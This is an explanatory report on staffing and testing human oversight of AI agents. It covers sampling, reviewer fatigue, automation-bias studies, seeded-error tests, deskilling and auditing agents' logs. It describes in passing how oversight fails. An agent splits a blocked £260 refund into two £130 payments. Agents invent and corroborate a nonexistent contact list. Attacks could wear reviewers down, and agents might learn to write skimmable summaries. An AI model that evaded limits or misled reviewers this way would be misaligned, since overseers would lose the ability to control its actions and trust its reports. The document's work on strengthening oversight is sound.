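A 1% sample of closed cases finds rare errors slowly. Suppose 0.1% of the 18,400 cases closed each day are wrong, which affects about 18 customers. Reviewers who recognise every error they see have about a 17% chance (1 − 0.999^184) of finding at least one in a random sample of 184. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to about 9%.

Over five days, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad case rises to about 60%, but by then around 90 customers have had the wrong outcome. To have a 95% chance of including one on the first day, reviewers would need to check around 3,000 closed cases, and that work alone would take more than 100 people.

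Even if reviewers find no errors in 184 cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.6% (the usual 95% upper limit), or nearly 300 wrong cases a day. One error in the sample would give an estimated rate of 0.5%, five times the true rate in this example. Managers should therefore treat a single error mainly as a reason to search for similar cases, and give little weight to the percentage.

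Directing part of the sample at risky groups makes reviewers much more likely to catch an error. Suppose all 18 errors come from the two-night hotel stays described earlier, and the agent closes 400 hotel claims a day. If reviewers take 60 of their 184 cases from the hotel claims, the chance of including at least one error rises to about 95% without adding any reviews. This works only if someone already suspects hotel claims, so the rest of the sample should stay random. Only the random part can reveal faults nobody has thought of.

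### When more review makes oversight worse

Having an agent escalate more cases without adding reviewers leaves less time to review each one. If the disputes agent escalates 16% of cases and the bank keeps 44 reviewers, the time for each escalated case falls from 6 minutes to about 3. Beyond some point, escalating more cases may let through more errors than it catches.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how this could happen. An automated guard gives each of 125 actions by a coding agent a risk score, and sends those above a threshold to one human reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches a floor of 20%:

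> reliability after *n* reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review and only 20% from the 65th onwards. A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalates it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Raising the escalation rate reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second, so the best rate is somewhere in between.

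| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, and Turan says the result follows from that assumption. The 125 actions are deliberately hard, which is partly why so many dangerous actions get through even at the best rate. One person decided which of them counted as dangerous, and those decisions are open to dispute. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, the "pragmatic" reviewer marked 87 as safe and the "cautious" one marked 45.

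The model also has only one reviewer, who never rests. Five fresh reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could check all 125 actions without missing any, so escalating everything would be the best policy. The simulation is therefore an argument against raising the escalation rate without adding reviewers. In the disputes example, each reviewer present handles about 51 cases a day, including samples. Nobody has measured whether that exceeds a dispute reviewer's capacity.

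Some field evidence, mostly from software, suggests that reviewers' attention declines. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to run a command. Most commands are harmless, so that rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one routine request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

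Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people at different points rather than tracking anyone as they tired. The testers were also in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. Even so, 17% is a very low starting point. Reviewers in this experiment were failing too early for fatigue to explain it, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect.

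The same users reject 39% of the plans that the coding agent presents for approval. People evidently push back when the question is substantial enough to think about, and a reviewer with twenty real decisions a day will probably do better than one with three hundred requests to click through. Many users have stopped answering the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

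*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over seven months as they repeatedly reviewed agent-written code for open-source projects. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute more to longer queues than to slower reading.

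They consider habituation under a growing workload the most likely explanation. They also note that the agents received updates during the period and that the study had no measure of whether the code improved. If it did, approving more of it with fewer comments would be sensible. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient, but better agents would also explain the difference. An approval rate of 37% is far below what rubber-stamping would produce. The study shows that reviewers' behaviour drifts within months, and a bank that measured its reviewers only during the pilot would not notice the change.

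### Several agents at once, and the signs of overload

The formula treats each case as the work of one agent. Suppose the bank splits the disputes agent into three, one to gather records, one to decide and one to write to the customer, and each escalates 8% of cases. If all three flag the same cases, the team stays at 44. If their flags are unrelated, about 22% of cases reach a person and the team has to grow to 107.

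Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster and in greater volume than their overseers can keep up with, and they note that the activity compounds as agents are added. Reviewing each case also gets slower, because the reasoning behind a decision is spread over several agents' records. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which four agents were organising an event. One of them invented a contact list of 93 people, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that then found the file took it as proof that the list existed, and the agents searched for the list for four days although people kept telling them there wasn't one. A reviewer who checked only the last agent's work would have seen a reference to a real file.

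The bank therefore needs to measure the minutes per case again whenever it adds an agent. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a sample of finished cases, and recording how long they take and which handovers between agents they miss.

Saturation can go on for a long time before any visible failure. The most useful signs are falling review times, near-universal approval and a growing backlog, though each can have a harmless cause:

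- Review times also fall when reviewers gain experience or get better screens. Checking whether they still open the underlying records helps to tell the difference.
- Near-universal approval may mean that the agent is good, or that it escalates cases it could safely have closed. If a colleague reworks some approved cases from scratch and finds errors that the reviewers passed, the approvals are too easy.
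- A backlog may be seasonal. It is more worrying if review times fall while it grows, since reviewers are then probably rushing.

A team that approves everything in ten seconds will have no backlog, so the absence of a backlog does not by itself show that there are enough reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. If the load exceeds this maximum, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

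### Whether any fixed ratio is safe

No regulator appears to have set a standard ratio of people to AI agents in offices, such as one person for every ten agents. No study supports one either, because research on oversight in real settings is only beginning, as Dhanorkar and colleagues note.

Most of the figures in circulation count deployed agents and don't measure whether anyone can supervise them. Techaisle's *144 AI Agents Per Human Employee* reports that ratio for midsized companies that have built their own agent systems, and 59 to one for small businesses. One agent that handles 20,000 disputes a day needs 44 reviewers in the example above, while a hundred agents that each draft one report a week might need a fraction of one person's time.

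Driverless cars offer the best-known ratio in live use. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Filling those 70 seats around the clock would take roughly 370 employees if each worked a 40-hour week and was present 80% of the time. The ratio can't be judged without knowing how often the cars request help, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey's inquiry disclosed this. According to the website Human Progress, regulators in China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. A ratio that looks prudent when a technology is new can become far too strict, or too lax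 if the machines take on harder work.

Cervical screening is a closer precedent because the law limits how much one person may review. US federal regulations (eCFR) allow a screener, or cytotechnologist, to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. Part-time screeners get a proportionate limit. The maximum may not be used as a performance target. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener based on their measured performance, and reassesses it at least every six months. A qualified person must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners called negative, before patients receive those results. At the disputes bank, a 10% sample would raise the chance of including at least one error each day from 17% to around 85%, and would increase the team from 44 people to 107.

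The daily slide limit has been hard to settle, particularly since machines began to help. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) recounts the history of two devices that pick out parts of a slide for a person to check. Their original instructions allowed up to 200 and 170 slides a day. By 2010 inspectors had found that both devices had trouble identifying certain abnormal cells, and that laboratories were calculating workloads wrongly. Regulators then weighted slides by how they were screened, while keeping the total capped at 100 a day. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the parts the machine selected, as one if the screener examines all of it by hand, and as one and a half if the screener does both. In 2011 a professional task force recommended a lower limit of 70 slides a day with such devices. In New York State, the Wadsworth Center (2026),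 the state's public health laboratory, has proposed lowering the limit for gynaecological slides from 100 to 80.

A disputes team could weight its cases in the same way. Approving a refund from the agent's summary might count as half a case and working through the full record as one, so that a reviewer with a difficult queue reaches the limit sooner. The bank would have to work out its own numbers, because customers' complaints vary much more than slides do.

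A staffing plan would also have to count the work that an AI system shifts to other reviewers. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, studied a Dallas laboratory that adopted an AI system for selecting the cells to examine. Cases per screener rose from 74.5 to 94.7 a day, but reviews by pathologists, the doctors who take the doubtful cases, rose from 106 to 145 a day. Because fewer pathologists were also on duty, each one's daily load nearly doubled, from 24.5 cases to 47.3. A plan that counted only the screeners would have shown a saving and left out this extra work. The laboratory found slightly more abnormal results than before, but it did not check them against biopsies, and one of the researchers works for the system's manufacturer.

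## Training reviewers, testing them and keeping their skills

The staffing formula is based on review time, so it gives the same number of reviewers for a team that catches every bad refund as for one that catches half. The catch rate depends on whether reviewers can do the task themselves, know how the agent fails, and still check closely after the agent has made sound decisions for months. A general AI course teaches only part of what reviewers need.

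### A training sequence

There seems to be no trial of a complete training programme for people who review AI agents. For a disputes reviewer, a sensible order would be:

1. **Settle disputes without the agent.** The trainee works from the raw records until their decisions match an experienced clerk's. A clerk with ten years in the job can demonstrate this in a day or two, but a new recruit may need months.
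2. **Learn what this agent may do and how it fails.** This covers the £200 limit, the records the agent can't open and its past mistakes, such as the two-night hotel stays. It should also cover deliberate deception. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.
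3. **Practise on recorded cases, some of them wrong.** The trainee decides each case before seeing the agent's answer, then finds out which answers were wrong and which record would have revealed it.
4. **Rehearse stopping and recovering.** The trainee halts one case, withdraws the agent's permission to pay, finds every customer affected by a fault and settles new claims by hand while the agent is off.
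5. **Review live cases under supervision.** A second reviewer checks the trainee's decisions before they take effect.
6. **Receive authorisation, then retest.** The bank authorises the reviewer for particular kinds of case, and tests them again at set intervals and whenever the agent changes substantially.

Most of the errors in the third step should leave no visible sign. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. People readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining confident. A trainee who practises only on cases where something looks odd will learn to look for errors only when something seems wrong, and could miss a mistaken refund described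 in a courteous letter.

### What general AI courses change

An AI-literacy course typically explains what language models are, how to write instructions for them and why they produce false information. It helps a deployer meet the legal duty on AI literacy. The training sequence, by contrast, covers one agent and one job, and ends with a pass-or-fail test.

Such courses change how people use AI. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about AI and how to write better prompts, then had them work on a ranking problem with a chatbot. After the lesson, the chatbot was less likely to repeat a user's mistaken ranking. But users' errors still influenced its advice and made both the advice and the final answers worse.

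Results from classrooms are mixed too. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task, but also cites a 2025 study in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on wrong ChatGPT recommendations. Using a tool skilfully and noticing when it is wrong may be different abilities.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most relevant test, a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included evaluating AI output critically. They each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians saw the original recommendations. The other half saw a set in which the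 researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the faulty.

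These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the groups scored equally on those cases, the faulty advice lowered scores on the other cases by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced this loss. But doctors with 20 hours of training, far more than most employees will get, still scored much lower when the AI's advice was faulty, even though they didn't have to look at it.

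### How often people follow wrong advice

Experience in the task itself gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
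|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a manager who looked only at those cases would have had no reason to prefer the experts. When the suggestions were incorrect, even the experts got most cases wrong. A smaller simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more senior trainees were much less susceptible to incorrect suggestions. This is a good reason to begin training by having people do the task without AI.

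*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a right decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice made people much less accurate than they were alone. The overall effect of AI therefore depends on how often it is wrong. Experimenters make it wrong unusually often so that they can measure the effect of its errors, so their results don't show that people do better without AI.

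The harm to reviewers' accuracy can be small with a real AI system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists were more accurate with AI help. Their accuracy fell after they saw the AI's answer in 32 observations (0.6%), 12 of which met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The trials with planted errors are still the better guide to what reviewers do when an agent fails, and the bank employs them for that situation.

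There is less evidence about agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise an agent that operates a web browser. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, the person and the agent together reached a wrong answer in ten of the twelve attempts. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in a shopping basket, although the browser showed only two.

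### Explanations, warnings and hiding the answer

The evidence is mostly discouraging on whether seeing an agent's reasoning helps reviewers catch more errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned their agent's display to set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, 12 new participants found errors faster. Their accuracy barely changed, however, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error. In an earlier test, a flowchart of the agent's process did worst of three designs. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process had looked reasonable.

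Studies of whether citing sources helps people judge AI advice have produced conflicting results. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations raised trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, while sources helped people tell them apart. But *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports mixed effects among 46 physicians. When the AI's answer came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong were more likely to adopt correct advice (77%, up from 34%), but those who had been right were much less likely to resist incorrect advice (35%, down from 92%). The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, so those already persuaded may have been too ready to say it did. A bank should still expect a reviewer to check less carefully on seeing a link to the refund policy, whether or not the policy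 applies.

Reviewers need to see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the approval request was uninformative. One such request showed a routine-looking command that ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see, so training would not have helped a reviewer judge it.

Warnings have better support, at least when they concern the case at hand. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without two additions. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was an accuracy score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on ratings by three different language models. Three of the six recommendations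 contained deliberate errors. Physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light also depends on the other models recognising the error. They may be better at spotting a mistake that a researcher inserted than one they would have made themselves. If the light is green for most real errors, it could make reviewers less careful.

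Another approach is to delay the agent's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own, since an answer they haven't seen can't sway them. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists both delaying the AI's answer and having people decide first among the measures researchers have tried against over-reliance. *AI Consilium* mentions a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether it served as a first or a second opinion, but higher average accuracy doesn't show which order better protects people when the AI is wrong.

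Reviewers take longer when they decide a case before seeing the agent's decision. If disputes reviewers did this for one in ten of their 1,600 escalated cases, and each of those took 10 minutes instead of 6, the bank would need two or three more employees. In return, it would get a steady supply of independent decisions to compare with the agent's.

### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Practice without the agent matters most if people lose skills by relying on it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the doctors worked with AI on some days and without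 it on others.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of almost 28 years in practice.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The workload grew from 795 examinations to 1,382, including those with AI, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed to this increase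 and doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found the fall. They also reported a detection rate of 25.3% in examinations with AI, lower than the doctors' rate before they had it. The doctors may have become so much less attentive that AI couldn't make up for it, but a busier clinic or a different mix of patients would also explain lower rates both with and without AI. In a later reply to critics, the researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating".

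Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) It measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment, the difference between 31.9% and 36.3% was not significant.

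The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

That explanation fits less well with *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study of 4,712 examinations over three years. The hospital had AI in half of its examination rooms throughout, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. But the study covered one hospital without randomisation, and doctors could have improved enough with practice over three years to mask a loss of skill.

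On this evidence, lasting deskilling is possible but unproven. Office agents could erode skills more than colonoscopy AI does, because a doctor using AI still examines every patient, while a disputes clerk who becomes a reviewer stops gathering the records and making the first decision. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the Polish study's title, recommend practising regularly with the AI off and measuring performance separately with and without it. In the disputes team, half a day of unaided practice every two weeks would take 5% of reviewing time and raise the team from 44 to 46. Nobody knows whether that is the right amount, so the bank should adjust it based on the unaided scores.

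### The case that oversight wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that three problems with overseeing agents reinforce each other. Overseers have to understand what the agent is doing, but it produces plans, tool calls and messages faster than a person can read them, and its account of its own reasoning may be misleading. They also have to stay attentive, but repeated approval encourages quick, habitual decisions. Over time, people who supervise a task instead of doing it lose the skill to judge it.

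Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may then train agents on these careless approvals. Because people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, an agent could learn to write them.

The experiments support the first two steps best. In the aquarium task and the experiment with hidden programming defects, people failed to understand an agent's work over a single session. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, described earlier, few people refused even at the start. Dissanayake and colleagues' results also suggest that attention recovers when a failure is visible, so people still care about errors. The claim about skills has weaker support because the colonoscopy studies conflict. The training loop is a plausible risk, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential one.

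They also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Another objection is that better displays will solve the problem. Their reply to this one is stronger, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a better display and accuracy hardly changed.

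The paper argues for a long list of remedies, including practice without AI, breaks, rotation, deciding before seeing the AI's answer, and planted errors. It doesn't test them in combination. Planted errors are a good place to start because they can show whether any of the other remedies is working.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To run a seeded-error test, the bank takes old disputes with known answers, introduces a mistake into some of them and mixes them all with the day's work. If a reviewer approves a test case, the software must stop it from paying out or sending a letter. Reviewers should know that the bank runs these tests, but not which cases are tests. The best errors to plant are ones the agent has made, since invented ones may be easier to spot.

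The test also needs sound cases with known answers, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get full marks. The bank should report both the share of errors caught and the share of sound cases wrongly rejected.

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors. Their estimated catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85% (by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples). The reviewer might be missing about half of all errors or only one in seven. With 56 catches out of 80, the estimate would still be 70%, but the interval would narrow to about 59% to 79%.

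Twenty errors are therefore too few to rank people. A reviewer whose true rate is 70% will score 17 or more about 11% of the time, and 11 or fewer about as often. With a pass mark of 15, the bank would fail about one in five reviewers whose true rate was 80% and pass about one in eight whose true rate was 60%. A low score is a reason for more practice and a second test, and only repeated low scores justify withdrawing someone's authorisation.

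Which errors a reviewer misses can be more informative than how many. Suppose the 20 errors were of four kinds, five of each, and the reviewer caught all the duplicate charges, all the wrong amounts, four of the outdated policies and none of the two-night stays. Someone who catches 70% of a given kind of error would miss all five only about once in 400 tests. This reviewer almost certainly doesn't know to check the length of the stay, and an hour of teaching might fix that.

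Pooling results gives a much more precise figure for the whole team. If each of the 44 reviewers is tested on 20 errors, the bank has 880 results, and a team rate of 70% would be uncertain by about three points either way. Reviewers need different sets of errors, because testing all 44 on the same 20 would mostly measure how hard those 20 are.

Even a precise test result may overstate how well the team catches real errors, because errors in a test have to be fairly common. A reviewer who meets one every 20 cases may stay more alert than one who meets a real error every few weeks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value when people work towards it. If bonuses depend on the score, reviewers will learn to recognise test cases. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of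 task or retraining.

### What a low override rate means

Many managers will look first at the override rate, the share of the agent's decisions that reviewers correct or reject. It costs nothing to collect, but on its own it can't distinguish a good agent from an inattentive reviewer. Both of these teams review 1,600 escalated cases a day:

| | Good agent, alert reviewers | Poor agent, inattentive reviewers |
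|---|---|---|
| Cases the agent gets wrong | 32 | 160 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 100% | 20% |
| Overrides | 32 | 32 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions approved | 0 | 128 |

A seeded-error test helps estimate how many errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors and override 32 cases a day, the agent probably makes about 46 errors a day (32 ÷ 0.7), and reviewers miss about 14 of them. If the 70% is based on only 20 planted errors, the number missed could be from about 6 to 35. The calculation assumes that every override was justified and that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones.

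The same comparison helps explain a fall in the override rate. If reviewers still catch as many planted errors as before, the agent has probably improved. If they catch fewer, inattention probably accounts for at least part of the fall, and the bank should not treat the lower rate as a reason to raise the agent's refund limit.

### Where the next reviewers will come from

The disputes bank can staff its first review team with experienced clerks, who learned by settling thousands of simple claims. The agent now settles those claims, so a new recruit would see mainly the difficult cases, with the agent's answer already attached. Recruits are also likely to be more easily misled, as the inexperienced radiologists were.

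Beginners can do worse on their own after AI has done the work for them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the next three problems, people who had used it performed worse than those who never had it, and were quicker to give up.

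Trainee doctors have fared better with colonoscopy AI. Inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian study did no worse after the AI was removed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that early training with AI improved trainees' later examinations, though it studied only six doctors. A likely reason for the difference is that colonoscopy AI points things out while the trainee still does the examination, whereas the fractions assistant could do the whole exercise, and a disputes agent is more like the fractions assistant.

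The bank can respond by giving some of the simple work back to people. It can measure how many cases a beginner needs, as medicine has. Pedersen and colleagues cite research that put the number of colonoscopies needed for adequate detection at 325 in male patients and 539 in female patients. Suppose a disputes clerk needs to work through 1,500 claims at 10 minutes each. That takes 250 hours, or about 45 working days at 5.5 hours a day, plus the checker's time.

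If the bank trains six people a year, they need 9,000 claims, about 0.2% of the 4.6 million that the agent would otherwise close in 250 working days, so there are plenty of cases to learn from. But the bank has to pay people to do work that the agent could do almost for free, and a manager under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to drop the training first. If that happened, the damage would not show until the experienced clerks began to leave.

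## Staffing an audit of an AI agent

An auditor could notice a cut in training much earlier, because auditors don't answer to the disputes manager and can compare the number of trainees with the number the bank planned. That comparison is a small part of an audit, which covers the agent, the people around it and the records they keep. Few people can audit all of this alone, so the bank has to work out which skills each step needs and who has them.

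Auditors of AI agents have no settled procedure to copy. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published work on auditing AI as part of a larger system, and found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. More than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and over half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor should be. For now, it is sensible to adapt the usual sequence of steps in an internal audit to the agent.

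### The audit step by step

1. **Fix the scope and criteria.** The lead auditor chooses the agent, the period and the rules, and turns each rule into a statement that records can prove or disprove. "The bank controls refunds properly" is too vague. "A reviewer approved every refund above £200 before the agent paid it" is testable. Experienced internal auditors can usually do this with help from compliance staff.
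2. **Confirm the inventory.** An IT auditor compares the bank's list of agents, models, tools and suppliers with its active logins and its invoices. If an agent is missing from the list, other controls have probably missed it too.
3. **Test permissions.** The IT auditor compares what the agent's logins allow with what the bank approved. A security tester then tries forbidden actions in a test copy, such as a refund of £201.
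4. **Reconstruct cases from the audit trail.** A data analyst joins the records from several systems, and someone who can settle disputes unaided judges whether the agent decided correctly. Audit departments often have an analyst. The disputes experts mostly work in the team under audit, so the bank may have to borrow one from another branch of the business.
5. **Rerun selected tasks.** An AI tester gives the agent old claims again, in a copy that can't pay anyone. The tester repeats each claim several times, because a language model can answer the same input differently. AI engineers and validators have this skill, but the ones who built or validated this agent can't do it for the audit.
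6. **Test whether human review works.** The auditor checks how the bank runs its seeded-error tests, repeats some of them, and looks at whether reviewers opened the underlying records. This takes some statistics as well as the disputes expert.
7. **Examine changes and incidents.** For each change to the model, instructions or limits, an IT auditor asks who tested it and who approved it. For each incident, someone has to check that the bank found every affected customer, which fraud and complaints investigators are used to doing.
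8. **Report and follow up.** The head of internal audit takes the findings to the board's audit committee, agrees deadlines and later sends someone to retest the repairs. Standing matters more here than technical skill.

For the disputes agent, this suggests a team of about six: a lead auditor, an IT auditor, a data analyst, a disputes expert, a security tester and an AI tester. Most would be needed for only part of the audit. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) also recommends mixed teams, chosen to suit the system, and separate training for each role. It advises updating that training as attacks, tools and laws change.

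The AI tester is probably the hardest to find, and the test results need careful reading. Rerunning a claim shows what the agent tends to do with it under test conditions. If the agent paid a refund in March and the supplier has replaced the model since then, a rerun may show very little about that refund.

### What the records have to contain

The audit team can only reconstruct what the bank recorded. *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* (Kale, 2026) reports that many organisations with agents already keep logs and require human approval for high-impact actions. But engineers usually design logs for fixing faults, and auditors need different information.

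Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, reduce those needs to five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the auditor can trust the evidence. A log can be good evidence for some of these questions and useless for the others.

Logs often leave out context that an auditor needs. Suppose the disputes agent tries to refund £260, the payment software blocks it for exceeding the limit, and the agent then pays two refunds of £130. If the log omits blocked attempts, the auditor sees only two ordinary refunds under the limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues for this reason that harm lies in a sequence of actions rather than a single one, and that an audit system has to preserve their order.

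Nian and colleagues also show that checking a rule can have three outcomes: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or nobody can tell. If a rule depends on a field that the log never records, nobody can tell, however many cases the auditor reads. For example, a log without approval times can't show that approval came before payment. The auditor should therefore compare each rule with the list of recorded fields in the first week, before anyone spends a month reading cases.

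Trust in the evidence depends on who can alter it. Nian and colleagues grade logs on four levels:

- Anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- Nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- A mathematical fingerprint links each entry to the one before it, so a later change shows up.
- A digital signature lets an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it.

At the lowest level, the audit depends on the honesty of the people under audit.

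Better records need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a software layer that checks each action before it happens and writes a signed record. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. Its records only partly show who was responsible, because they are more reliable for identifying which agent acted than for tracing the chain of people and agents that led to the action.

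Working out afterwards which agent wrote what is a poor substitute for recording it at the time. One method hides statistical marks in each agent's wording so that an auditor with the key can identify which agent wrote each passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in its main tests, but its attribution score fell to between 22% and 24% when the researchers removed every agent identifier.

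*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides responsibility for record-keeping. The agent's developer should build logs that capture inputs, tool use, results and rejected plans, and the deployer should protect those logs from tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the audit trail coherent. A bank that buys its agent therefore needs to secure access to these records in its contract, or its auditors may have to ask the supplier for evidence about the supplier's own product.

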